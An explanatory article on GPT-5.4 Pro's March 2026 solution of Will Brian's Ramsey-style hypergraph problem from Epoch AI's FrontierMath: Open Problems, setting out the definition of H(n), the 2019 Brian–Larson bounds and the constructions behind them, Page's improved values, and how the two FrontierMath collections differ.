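# GPT-5.4 Pro's solution of a Ramsey-style hypergraph problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems

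## What happened in March 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

In March 2026 OpenAI's AI model GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open research problem about hypergraphs, which are collections of overlapping sets of points. Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, had contributed the problem to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematical problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price prompted the model to produce the solution, and Brian confirmed that it was correct. Epoch AI's announcement, *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, described this as the first time an AI system had solved a problem in the collection.

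The result concerns H(n), the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point lies in at least one of its sets and no choice of sets covers more than n points exactly once. GPT-5.4 Pro first found hypergraphs that improved the standard lower bound on H(n) by a constant factor. It then used a more general construction to prove that H(n) grows like n ln n.

Brian and Larson (2019), in *Choosing Between Incompatible Ideals*, introduced H(n), proved upper and lower bounds on it and conjectured how fast it grows. Brian says they could not prove the conjecture then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI opened the FrontierMath: Open Problems collection on 27 January 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI in math*), and Brian's problem was in it when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March. The solution and its announcement both came before the end of March, and that month's edition of Epoch AI's newsletter,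 *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported them. A third person, Geby Jaff, got a solution from an AI model shortly after Barreto and Price did. On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem from the collection, having decided in hindsight that it was not notable enough to include.

Neither Barreto nor Price was a professional mathematician. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, which covers a different problem that Price gave to ChatGPT, describes Barreto as a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge who occasionally collaborates with Price. In late 2025 the two began giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from a website of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Barreto said in 2026 that he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves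 a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. That connection is relevant when judging his account of the model, but doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in two versions. Fortune (2026) described Pro as the more powerful one, for users who need the best performance on complex tasks. The versions differ in how much computation they do before answering. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-5.4 Pro*, says that Pro "uses more compute to think harder" and that some requests take several minutes. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes) for Pro, twelve times the price for ordinary GPT-5.4. OpenAI gives 31 August 2025 as the end of the model's knowledge, so its training data could have contained Brian and Larson's paper, but not the problem as Epoch published it five months later.

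### Two collections called FrontierMath

Press reports often confuse two things that Epoch AI calls FrontierMath. The older one, FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, is a set of several hundred difficult problems whose writers already know the answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics. Every problem has one definite answer, often a whole number, which the model returns through a short Python function. Almost all the problems are secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the set held 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4 after a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

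FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. The pilot contained 14 problems, and when it opened, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reported that, to Epoch's knowledge, no human or AI system had solved any of them. Epoch has no answer key, so it accepts only problems for which a program, called the verifier, can test a proposed solution directly. Contributors rate in advance how much a solution would matter, on a scale from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", and Brian's problem received the lowest rating.

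GPT-5.4 Pro made news on both collections in the same month, which helps explain the confusion. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* refers to the model's scores on the examination, 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, which predate the June correction. The model also solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author already knew the answer. In the same pre-release test, GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the Open Problems. Barreto and Price got their solution from it within weeks, so one failed round of testing was a poor guide to what the model could do.

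An article by remio confuses the two collections. It reports the hypergraph solution as a success on a "leak-proof" benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems, but Brian's problem was always public. Epoch had put the full text on its website and invited readers to try it on AI systems, and the underlying question had been in print for years. Secrecy guards against models memorising a benchmark's known answers, whereas an open problem needs some assurance that nobody had already solved it.

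The two collections are also funded differently. OpenAI paid to develop Tiers 1–4 and has exclusive access to a large part of the problems and solutions. Schmidt Sciences supported Open Problems with a grant. Epoch AI develops Open Problems independently and is its sole owner, although OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers.

### Hypergraphs and bounds

A hypergraph is a set of points, called vertices, together with a collection of subsets of those points, called edges. In an ordinary graph, drawn as dots joined by lines, each edge joins exactly two vertices, but an edge of a hypergraph can contain any number of them. For example, the vertices could be people and the edges committees, which can differ in size and share members.

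Brian's description of the problem for Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* includes a small example with eight vertices, numbered 1 to 8, and four edges. The edges are the sets {1, 3, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 8}.

Suppose we choose the first and third edges. Vertices 4 and 5 lie in both, while 1, 3, 6 and 7 each lie in exactly one, so this choice uniquely covers those four vertices. Checking all 15 ways to choose one or more of the four edges shows that none uniquely covers more than four vertices. In the problem's terms, the hypergraph stays within a budget of 4.

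This example has eight vertices, so H(4), the largest number of vertices possible under that limit, is at least 8. A statement of this form is called a lower bound. An explicit construction is enough to prove it, because the maximum can't be smaller than a known example. Anyone can check the example without knowing how it was found or trusting whoever found it. To prove a lower bound on H(n) for every n, the construction has to be a method that produces a suitable hypergraph for each n, with a proof that the method always works.

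An upper bound is a claim that no hypergraph within the budget has more than a certain number of vertices. Examples cannot establish it, however many one collects, since the next one might be larger. It takes an argument that covers every hypergraph at once. Brian and Larson found such an argument, and it gives

H(n) ≤ n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n).

The sum in brackets is the n-th harmonic number, h_n. For n = 4 the right-hand side is 8⅓, and H(4) is a whole number, so it can be at most 8. The example above has 8 vertices, so H(4) is exactly 8. The lower and upper bounds are rarely equal for larger n. At n = 15, Brian and Larson's lower bound was 43 and their upper bound was 49.

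### Why the problem is "Ramsey-style"

Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, studies structures that must appear once an object is large enough. In its best-known small case, any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other, but a group of five may include neither. In Brian's problem, the unavoidable structure is a set of edges such that many vertices each belong to exactly one of them.

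Brian and Larson prove a simple result of this kind. If a hypergraph has more than n² vertices, each in at least one edge, then some set of its edges covers more than n vertices exactly once each. For a finite hypergraph, the proof starts by removing edges one at a time, as long as every vertex still lies in some remaining edge. When no more can be removed, each remaining edge has at least one vertex that belongs to no other remaining edge, since otherwise that edge could be removed too. If some remaining edge has more than n vertices, that edge alone covers all of its vertices exactly once. If every remaining edge has at most n vertices, there must be more than n edges to cover more than n² vertices. The set of all remaining edges then covers more than n vertices exactly once, because each edge has at least one vertex that no other edge in the set contains.

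For n = 4, this argument shows that 17 vertices are enough to exceed the limit, but the true threshold is 9, because H(4) = 8. The bound n² is therefore far too large, and most work on H(n) has tried to find the right replacement.

### What "grows like n ln n" means

The natural logarithm ln n increases without limit, but very slowly. It is about 6.9 when n is a thousand and 13.8 when n is a million. The function n ln n therefore grows a little faster than n and much more slowly than n². Brian and Larson's upper bound grows at about this rate. The harmonic number h_n is close to ln n + 0.577, so the bound is close to n ln n + 0.577n.

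The first of those two terms, n ln n, is the leading term because the second becomes negligible compared with it as n grows. The second term is about 8% of the first at n = 1,000 and about 4% at a million. The number that multiplies n ln n, here 1, is the leading coefficient. "H(n) grows like n ln n" means that H(n) divided by n ln n approaches 1 as n grows. This doesn't give the exact value of H(n) for any particular n, and it implies nothing about n = 15.

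Brian and Larson's lower bound, k_n, also grows like n ln n, but with a smaller coefficient. Its leading term is (1/2) n log₂ n, or about 0.72 n ln n. Before March 2026, mathematicians therefore knew H(n) up to a constant factor, with the coefficient between about 0.72 and 1. Brian and Larson conjectured that the coefficient was 1, which would mean that better hypergraphs existed than anyone had found.

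### The benchmark question and the conjecture

For the benchmark question, Epoch asked AI systems to write a program, not to prove this conjecture. According to the prompt on the problem's page, Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, the program must take n and output a hypergraph with at least c × k_n vertices, where c can be any constant greater than 1. The improvement must be in effect by n = 15.

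Neither statement implies the other. A solver could answer the benchmark question with a gain of one or two per cent without determining the leading coefficient. A proof of the conjecture would guarantee an improvement on k_n for all sufficiently large n, but that might only mean n far above 15, and the proof might not provide a usable program. Epoch AI blurs this difference in its announcement by calling the solved problem a conjecture from the 2019 paper.

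GPT-5.4 Pro settled both, at different points in one conversation. In the transcript that Epoch AI published, the model's first reply answers the benchmark question with c = 57/56, a gain of just under 2%. At n = 15 the new construction has 44 vertices, up from 43 in the old one. The model produced the construction that raises the leading coefficient of the lower bound to 1 only later, after the users had pointed it to Brian and Larson's paper and asked how far the constant could go. The two results also appear as separate theorems in Reservoir's *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a version of the argument written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

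Proving the conjecture required lower and upper bounds with the same coefficient. Brian and Larson had proved the upper bound in 2019, and GPT-5.4 Pro supplied the matching lower bound. A 2% gain at the benchmark's starting point would not have made the bounds match. Brian singled out this agreement when he commented on the solution for Epoch AI: "The matching lower and upper bounds are quite good for Ramsey-theoretic problems".

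## Partitions in a hypergraph and the number H(n)

Brian and Larson define H(n) using what they call a partition in a hypergraph. This consists of a set D of vertices and a collection P of the hypergraph's edges such that each vertex in D lies in exactly one edge of P. The size of the partition is the number of vertices in D.

Here only D has to be split into pieces that don't overlap, whereas a partition elsewhere in mathematics splits the whole set that way. The chosen edges may overlap outside D, and some vertices may not be in any of them. In Epoch's eight-vertex example, the edges {1, 3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6, 7} form a partition with D = {1, 3, 6, 7}. D leaves out 4 and 5, which are in both edges, and 2 and 8, which are in neither.

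D need not contain every vertex that qualifies. With the same two edges, D = {1, 6} gives a partition of size 2. A hypergraph with a partition of size m therefore has partitions of every smaller size too, and only the largest matters. For a given P, the largest possible D consists of all the vertices that P uniquely covers. In the transcript that Epoch AI published, GPT-5.4 Pro began its first reply by restating the problem without D. If u(P) stands for the number of vertices that P uniquely covers, a hypergraph has no partition larger than n exactly when

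u(P) ≤ n for every choice of edges P.

H(n) is the largest number of vertices in a hypergraph that has no isolated vertices (vertices in no edge) and contains no partition of size greater than n.

If isolated vertices were allowed, the number of vertices would have no maximum. An isolated vertex never lies in exactly one chosen edge, so it adds to the vertex count without using any of the budget. Adding a million of them to the eight-vertex example would leave its budget at 4.

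### The eight-vertex example in full

Call the four edges A = {1, 3, 4, 5}, B = {2, 3, 4, 5}, C = {4, 5, 6, 7} and D = {4, 5, 6, 8}. From here on, D refers only to this edge. There are 15 ways to choose at least one of the four edges.

| Edges chosen | Uniquely covered vertices | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 |
| D | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 4 |
| A, B | 1, 2 | 2 |
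| A, C | 1, 3, 6, 7 | 4 |
| A, D | 1, 3, 6, 8 | 4 |
| B, C | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 4 |
| B, D | 2, 3, 6, 8 | 4 |
| C, D | 7, 8 | 2 |
| A, B, C | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4 |
| A, B, D | 1, 2, 6, 8 | 4 |
| A, C, D | 1, 3, 7, 8 | 4 |
| B, C, D | 2, 3, 7, 8 | 4 |
| A, B, C, D | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 4 |

The highest count is 4, which confirms that H(4) ≥ 8.

The number 4 keeps recurring because the six outer vertices never contribute more than four. Among vertices 1, 2 and 3, choosing A without B uniquely covers 1 and 3, choosing B without A uniquely covers 2 and 3, and choosing both uniquely covers 1 and 2, because 3 then lies in two chosen edges. C and D behave the same way on vertices 6, 7 and 8, so each group of three contributes at most two.

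Vertices 4 and 5 lie in all four edges, so they count only when we choose a single edge. In that case the other pair of edges contributes nothing, and the total is again four. The two shared vertices add to the hypergraph's size without raising its maximum. Both the old lower bound on H(n) and GPT-5.4 Pro's improvement depend on vertices like these, which lie in so many edges that they rarely count.

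### Why H(n) is finite

H(n) exists only if there is a limit on how many vertices the hypergraphs allowed by its definition can have. Brian and Larson show that the finite ones have at most n² vertices, because removing superfluous edges leaves at most n edges, each with at most n vertices.

The number of edges initially has no such limit. We could add a fifth edge {3, 6} to the example, and the bound of 4 would still hold. But that edge is superfluous, because every vertex already lies in some other edge. Deleting it leaves no vertex isolated and cannot produce a higher count, since any choice from the remaining edges was already available. Brian and Larson call a hypergraph economical when it has no superfluous edges.

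Deleting edges one by one may never end in an infinite hypergraph, so this case needs an extra step. We take any finite set W of more than n² vertices and trim every edge to its vertices in W. There are only finitely many distinct trimmed edges, so the finite argument applies, and some collection of them covers more than n vertices of W exactly once each. We then replace each trimmed edge in the collection with one original edge it came from. This doesn't change which vertices of W each edge contains, so the infinite hypergraph also has a partition of size greater than n.

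The bound n² is loose because it allows for n disjoint edges of n vertices each. For n greater than 1, such a hypergraph would break the limit of n uniquely covered vertices, since choosing all its edges would uniquely cover all n² vertices. Edges have to overlap heavily to stay within the limit, and Brian and Larson's sharper bound of n × h_n accounts for this overlap.

The limit of n edges also makes examples easy to check. A hypergraph with n edges has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of edges. That is 63 sets for n = 6 and 32,767 for n = 15, and a computer can go through all of them quickly.

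### The known values

Mathematicians know H(n) exactly only for small n. The table compares the values in Brian's background document for Epoch AI with Brian and Larson's general bounds, with the upper bound rounded down.

| n | Lower bound k_n | H(n) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 6 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
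| 7 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

For n up to 4, the upper and lower bounds agree, which determines H(n). Brian's document mistakenly includes n = 5 among these cases. The upper-bound formula gives about 11.4 for n = 5, which does not rule out 11. The 2019 paper rules it out with a separate argument.

Suppose a hypergraph had 11 vertices and no set of its edges uniquely covered more than five of them. We may assume that every edge is needed to cover the vertices, so there are at most five edges. Brian and Larson first show that some edge E must have five vertices. Any other edge contains at most two vertices outside E. If it contained three, it would share at most two with E, and the pair would uniquely cover at least six. Six vertices lie outside E, and at most four edges remain to cover them, so two edges F and G must each contain two of these vertices, with none in common. If F and G together miss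 at least two vertices of E, then E, F and G uniquely cover at least six. If they miss at most one, then at least two vertices of E lie in exactly one of F and G, because each contains at most three vertices of E. Together with the four outside E, F and G then uniquely cover at least six. Both cases contradict the limit of five, so H(5) = 10.

The upper bound is exact at n = 6. Brian and Larson found two different hypergraphs with 14 vertices and a budget of 6. Brian recalls that they were difficult to find, although anyone can check them by hand in a few minutes.

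The value H(7) = 17 comes from a computer search. In 2022, Lauren Ostrea, an undergraduate, wrote a Java program for her honours project that searched systematically for hypergraphs with 17 and 18 vertices and a budget of 7. It found one with 17 vertices and ran overnight to establish that there was none with 18. The 17-vertex example can be checked by hand, but ruling out 18 vertices depends on the program having covered every case. A year earlier, *Improved Bounds on a Combinatorial Problem* (Page, 2021), a master's thesis supervised by Brian, had described the values of H as unknown for larger n.

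The same method soon becomes impractical as n grows. For n = 15 and 45 vertices, Brian considered only hypergraphs with 15 edges of 14 or 15 vertices each, a restriction suggested by the known small examples. That still left about 3.3 × 10¹⁶³ candidates. A machine checking 10¹⁸ per second would need around 10¹³⁸ years. A construction that exploits the structure of the problem avoids this blind search.

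### Where the problem came from

H(n) came out of a question about infinite series. A series is conditionally convergent if it has a finite sum but the sum of the absolute values of its terms is infinite. The standard example is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ...

The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. Brian says that a set of indices, meaning positions in the series, "sends a series to infinity" when the terms at those positions add up to plus or minus infinity. A set does not qualify if its partial sums oscillate forever without tending to either.

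*The subseries number* (Brendle, Brian and Hamkins, 2018) studies how many index sets are needed to make every conditionally convergent series diverge along at least one of them. The answer is uncountable, meaning larger than the number of whole numbers. Brian then asked for the smallest number of conditionally convergent series that can't all be sent to infinity by a single index set. *Three conditionally convergent series* (Brian, 2018) reports that the answer is 4, although he had expected another uncountable number. Any three such series can be sent to infinity by a single index set, but some collections of four can't.

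With two series, it is enough to sort the indices into four groups according to the signs of the two terms. One of the groups, or a union of two, always works. Sorting by sign can fail for three series, and Brian gives this example:

- x: 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + ...
- y: 1 + 0 − 1/3 + 0 + 1/5 + 0 − ...
- z: 0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + ...

An index set that sends y to infinity must contain enough odd indices that the positive terms it selects from x have an infinite sum. To send z to infinity, it must also contain enough even indices that the negative terms it selects from x have an infinite sum. A set that does both can still send x to infinity, but only if one sign consistently outweighs the other. Most of Brian's proof for three series goes into arranging this.

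The mathematician Fedor Nazarov constructed the four series for which no index set works, and posted them on the forum MathOverflow in reply to a question from Brian. He divided the indices into consecutive blocks of rapidly increasing even length. In the table, m is the block's number, L is its length, and each pattern repeats until the block ends.

| Series | Terms in odd-numbered blocks | Terms in even-numbered blocks |
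|---|---|---|
| a | 1/m, −1/m, ... | 1/m, −1/m, ... |
| b | 1/m, −1/m, ... | −1/m, 1/m, ... |
| c | 1/L, −1/L, ... | 0, 0, ... |
| d | 0, 0, ... | 1/L, −1/L, ... |

The terms of c are tiny, so their sum over an index set can go to infinity only if the set includes many more terms of one sign than the other in infinitely many odd-numbered blocks. The blocks grow so fast that each of these selections outweighs all earlier terms of a and b, and it pushes both sums in the same direction. For the sum of d to go to infinity, the set must make similar selections in even-numbered blocks. There a and b have opposite signs, so the selections push their sums in opposite directions. One of these two sums therefore changes sign infinitely often.

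### From series to hypergraphs

One index set cannot always handle every series, which raises the question of how many it can handle. Brian and Larson answered a more general question, in which ideals replace the series. An ideal on a set X is a family of subsets regarded as small. Every finite subset of X is small, as is any subset of a small set and the union of any two small sets. The ideal is proper if X itself is not small. Two proper ideals are incompatible if X splits into two parts, one small for the first ideal and the other small for the second. A subset of X "chooses between" the two ideals if it is small for exactly one of them.

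A conditionally convergent series gives such a pair of ideals. One ideal contains the index sets whose positive terms have a finite sum, and the other contains those whose negative terms do. The indices of the positive terms and the remaining indices split the whole set as required. If an index set belongs to exactly one of the ideals, either its positive terms or its negative terms have an infinite sum, but not both, so the subseries over that set diverges to ∞ or −∞.

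The converse can fail. If an index set sends both y and z to infinity, then the positive terms it selects from x sum to infinity and the negative terms sum to minus infinity, so the set is small for neither of x's ideals. Therefore no set chooses between the ideals in all three pairs, although some set does send all three series to infinity.

Brian and Larson write I(n) for the smallest number of pairs of incompatible ideals that guarantees a single set choosing between the ideals in at least n of the pairs. The example with x, y and z shows that three pairs are not enough for n = 3, and I(3) is 4.

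To bound I(n), Brian and Larson turn the pairs of ideals into a hypergraph. They use only those subsets of X that are small for at least one ideal in every pair. For each pair, such a subset either chooses between the two ideals or is small for both. Each pair is a vertex, and each of these subsets gives an edge containing the pairs whose ideals it chooses between. Brian and Larson prove that every pair lies in at least one edge, so no vertex is isolated.

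If there are more than H(n) pairs, some choice of edges uniquely covers more than n of them. Take the union of the corresponding subsets. For each uniquely covered pair, one of these subsets chooses between the two ideals and all the others are small for both. Adding sets that are small for both ideals cannot change the outcome, so the union also chooses between them. It therefore chooses between at least n + 1 pairs, which proves

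I(n + 1) ≤ H(n) + 1.

The "exactly one edge" requirement is there because taking a union can lose a choice. If two of the subsets choose between the same pair of ideals in opposite ways, their union belongs to neither ideal, so it does not choose between them. If they choose in the same way, their union makes the same choice. The hypergraph does not record which way each subset chose, so only vertices in exactly one edge can safely be counted.

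Any upper bound on H(n) therefore carries over to ideals and from there to series. For example, since H(4) = 8, any nine conditionally convergent series include five that a single index set sends to infinity. A lower bound on I(n + 1) also gives one on H(n), which is how Brian and Larson obtained k_n. But a lower bound on H(n) gives no lower bound on I(n + 1), so GPT-5.4 Pro's larger hypergraphs do not produce harder collections of ideals or series. They do show that an upper bound on I(n) derived from H(n) can never have a leading term smaller than n ln n.

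The two sides of the inequality are equal for n = 1 to 5. For n = 6, the 2019 paper does not determine whether I(7) is 14 or 15, and the inequality would be strict if it is 14. The gap is wider for series. Brian and Larson extended Nazarov's example to a collection of 2n series in which no single index set sends more than n + 2 to infinity, so at least 2n − 5 series are needed to guarantee n. This lower bound grows linearly in n, while the upper bound from H(n) grows like n ln n.

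### How it differs from a classical Ramsey number

Brian and Larson describe the question about ideals as Ramsey-theoretic. The hypergraph version has the same form, because a partition of size n + 1 becomes unavoidable at H(n) + 1 vertices.

In the classical problem about acquaintances and strangers, every pair of people is one of two types, and the goal is to find a group in which all the pairs are the same type. Brian's problem doesn't divide edges into two types, and its edges can have any size up to n. The number of people needed to guarantee k mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers grows exponentially with k, whereas H(n) grows only slightly faster than n.

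Computing a Ramsey number exactly requires finding an example just below the threshold and ruling out every larger one, as Ostrea's program did for H(7). Epoch's question required only better examples.

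## What was known before and what the problem asked

A solver had to beat the examples given by a recursive construction in the 2019 paper. For each n, Brian and Larson draw a tree T_n, which starts from a single vertex at the bottom (the root) and branches upward. The hypergraph has the same vertices as the tree, and its edges are the paths from the root up to a leaf, which is a vertex with nothing above it.

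### The trees behind the lower bound

T_1 is a single vertex. For larger n, the tree T_n begins with a trunk of ⌊n/2⌋ vertices in a line, where the brackets mean rounding down. Two smaller trees, T_⌊n/2⌋ and T_⌊(n+1)/2⌋, whose indices add up to n, grow from the top of the trunk. They are identical if n is even, and the second has an index one larger if n is odd.

T_3 has a trunk of one vertex, r. On one side is T_1, a single vertex a. On the other is T_2, which consists of a vertex b with two leaves, c and d. The hypergraph therefore has five vertices and three edges:

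{r, a}, {r, b, c}, {r, b, d}.

Individually, these edges uniquely cover 2, 3 and 3 vertices. Either pair that includes {r, a} uniquely covers 3. The other pair uniquely covers only c and d, and all three edges together uniquely cover a, c and d. No choice of edges uniquely covers more than 3 vertices, so H(3) is at least 5.

T_4 is the eight-vertex example from Epoch's problem statement. Vertices 4 and 5 are its trunk, leaves 1 and 2 are attached to vertex 3, and leaves 7 and 8 are attached to vertex 6.

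No choice of paths in T_n uniquely covers more than n vertices. We prove this by induction, and the bound clearly holds for T_1. For larger n, we assume that it holds for the two smaller trees in T_n. A single path uniquely covers the ⌊n/2⌋ vertices of the trunk and at most ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ more in the smaller tree it enters, for a total of at most n. Two or more paths all run through the trunk, so no trunk vertex is uniquely covered, and the two smaller trees contribute at most ⌊n/2⌋ + ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ = n.

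The trunk therefore enlarges the hypergraph without using any extra budget. Adding up the three parts of the tree gives the number of its vertices:

k_1 = 1, and k_n = ⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊(n+1)/2⌋.

For n = 15 this is 7 + k_7 + k_8 = 7 + 16 + 20 = 43. For n = 20 it is 10 + 25 + 25 = 60.

The growth rate is easiest to see when n is a power of two. T_16 has 16 leaves. Below them are one trunk of 8 vertices, two trunks of 4, four of 2 and eight of 1, so each of the four levels adds 8 vertices and the total is 48. For any power of two, T_n has n leaves and log₂ n levels of n/2 vertices each, which gives ½ n log₂ n + n. For other values of n, Brian and Larson prove that k_n is greater than ½ n log₂ n − ½ n + ½. The leading term is ½ n log₂ n in both cases.

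These trees often leave much of the budget unused. If we choose several paths that all enter the same half of T_n, no trunk vertex is uniquely covered, and the other half contains no chosen path. The paths then uniquely cover at most about n/2 vertices, although the budget allows n.

This waste arises because Brian and Larson designed the trees to give a lower bound for the question about ideals, which has a stricter counting rule. Under that rule, a vertex can still count when several chosen edges contain it, provided that they all assign it the same direction. In their construction, the direction at a trunk vertex depends on which way the path turns at the next fork. Paths that enter the same half therefore assign the same directions along the trunk, so its vertices count. The trees stay within n even under this rule, but a hypergraph for H(n) doesn't have to.

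### The averaging proof of the upper bound

Brian and Larson prove that H(n) is at most n × h_n by adding up the uniquely covered vertices over every possible choice of edges. They consider a hypergraph that stays within the budget n and has no superfluous edges. It has at most n edges, and adding empty edges brings the number to exactly n without changing any vertex count.

The first step is to sort the vertices by degree, the number of edges that contain a given vertex. Let v_d be the number of vertices of degree d. Every degree lies between 1 and n, so the quantity to bound is v_1 + v_2 + ... + v_n.

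Next, we fix a number j between 0 and n − 1 and delete j of the n edges in every possible way. Let C(n, j) be the number of ways to do this. After each deletion, the remaining edges uniquely cover at most n vertices, so the counts of uniquely covered vertices over all the deletions add up to at most n × C(n, j).

We can also work out this total one vertex at a time. After a deletion, the remaining edges uniquely cover a vertex of degree d exactly when one of its d edges is left. There are d possibilities for that edge. The deletion removes the vertex's other d − 1 edges, and the remaining j − d + 1 deleted edges must come from the n − d edges that don't contain the vertex. The vertex therefore counts d × C(n − d, j − d + 1) times, and adding over all vertices gives

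Σ v_d × d × C(n − d, j − d + 1) ≤ n × C(n, j),

where the sum runs over the degrees d from 1 to j + 1.

Each j gives a different constraint. For j = 0 we delete nothing, so only vertices of degree 1 count and the inequality reduces to v_1 ≤ n. For j = n − 1 we keep a single edge each time, and the inequality means that the edge sizes add up to at most n².

If we added the inequalities as they are, vertices of low degree would dominate the sum. With n = 15, a vertex of degree 1 counts in 16,384 of the possible choices, but a vertex in all 15 edges counts in only 15. Brian and Larson correct for this by dividing the inequality for j by C(n − 1, j) before adding, which gives each choice that leaves out j edges the weight 1/C(n − 1, j).

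With these weights, every vertex contributes exactly n to the total, whatever its degree. For a vertex of degree d, a standard identity for binomial coefficients turns the weighted sum into

d × [C(d − 1, d − 1) + C(d, d − 1) + ... + C(n − 1, d − 1)] / C(n − 1, d − 1).

The terms in square brackets lie along a diagonal of Pascal's triangle and add up to C(n, d). Dividing the sum by C(n − 1, d − 1) gives n/d, and multiplying by d then gives n. The left-hand side of the combined inequality is therefore n times the number of vertices.

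On the right-hand side, C(n, j) / C(n − 1, j) equals n/(n − j). As j runs from 0 to n − 1, these fractions run through n/n, n/(n − 1) and so on up to n/1, and their sum is n × h_n. The combined inequality is

n × (number of vertices) ≤ n × (n × h_n),

and dividing by n completes the proof.

The weights are easier to describe by the number of edges we keep. If we keep s = n − j edges, the same weight can be written as 1/C(n − 1, s − 1). The table applies this to the eight-vertex example, where n = 4. Its last three columns show how much vertices of different degrees contribute.

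| Edges kept | Number of choices | Weight of each choice | Vertex 1 (in 1 edge) | Vertex 3 (in 2 edges) | Vertex 4 (in 4 edges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Vertex 4 counts only when we keep a single edge, but those choices have enough weight to give it the same total as vertex 1. The weights of all 15 choices add up to 4 + 2 + 4/3 + 1 = 8⅓, which is the upper bound n × h_n for n = 4.

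The proof also accounts for any gap between the bound and the number of vertices in a particular hypergraph. A hypergraph with n edges would have exactly n × h_n vertices if every choice of edges used the whole budget. In the eight-vertex example, only A with B and C with D fall short. Each pair uniquely covers two vertices instead of four, which wastes 2, and has weight 1/3, so the total weighted waste is 4/3. Dividing by n = 4 gives 1/3, the difference between 8⅓ and 8.

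A better lower bound therefore needs hypergraphs in which most of the weight falls on choices that use nearly all of the budget. GPT-5.4 Pro's general construction uses the weights 1/C(n − 1, s − 1) for this. In the transcript published by Epoch AI, these weights determine how many new vertices the model adds for each combination of building blocks.

### The gap and the conjecture

The leading terms of the two bounds are about 0.72 n ln n and n ln n, but the terms of order n keep the bounds closer together at moderate sizes. At n = 1,024, the tree has 6,144 vertices, which is 80% of the upper bound of 7,689. At n = 1,048,576, it has about 11.5 million, which is 76% of the upper bound of about 15.1 million. The percentage keeps falling towards 72 as n grows.

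Brian and Larson state their conjecture that the upper bound has the right leading coefficient as

H(n) = n ln n + o(n log n),

where o(n log n) stands for an error that becomes negligible compared with n log n as n grows.

In his background document for Epoch AI, Brian explained why he expected this. The upper bound was much harder to prove, whereas the argument for the lower bound felt "somewhat coarse and inefficient". The small cases also supported this expectation, since the tree falls one vertex short at n = 6 and n = 7.

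The small cases are weaker evidence than Brian suggests. The bounds also disagree at n = 5, where the tree bound is exact, and at n = 7 neither bound is exact. A one-vertex difference at these sizes could just as well come from the terms of order n, which don't affect the leading coefficient.

### Page's better values

Jacob Page, a master's student at Charlotte, had already improved on the trees. He noticed that k_n looked relatively strong when n was a power of two and weaker in between. His 2021 thesis gives a different family of hypergraphs that raises the weaker values.

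Page arranges the vertices in tiers. The top tier has n vertices, each in an edge of its own. Below it are several tiers of ⌊n/2⌋ vertices, and from one tier to the next the number of edges containing a vertex roughly doubles. At the bottom are vertices that lie in every edge. If n = 2^k + m, with m between 2 and 2^k + 1, there are k middle tiers and m bottom vertices, so the total is

n + k × ⌊n/2⌋ + m.

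For n = 6 this gives k = 2 and m = 2. The six edges are placed in a circle and numbered 1 to 6. Six vertices lie in one edge each. Three more lie in two edges each (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6). Another three lie in four neighbouring edges each (1 to 4, 3 to 6, and 5 round to 2). The last two vertices lie in all six edges. The total is 14 vertices, the most the upper bound allows, whereas T_6 has 13.

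T_6 and Page's hypergraph differ in how their groups overlap. T_6 divides its six edges into two sets of three, and edges from different sets share no vertices outside the trunk. In Page's hypergraph, the groups of four overlap around the circle, and fewer choices waste budget.

Brian's document for Epoch lists both lower bounds next to the upper bound for n from 15 to 30. These are some of the rows:

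| n | Tree (k_n) | Page | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43 | 43 | 49 |
| 16 | 48 | 48 | 54 |
| 18 | 53 | 56 | 62 |
| 20 | 60 | 64 | 71 |
| 24 | 76 | 80 | 90 |
| 30 | 101 | 104 | 119 |

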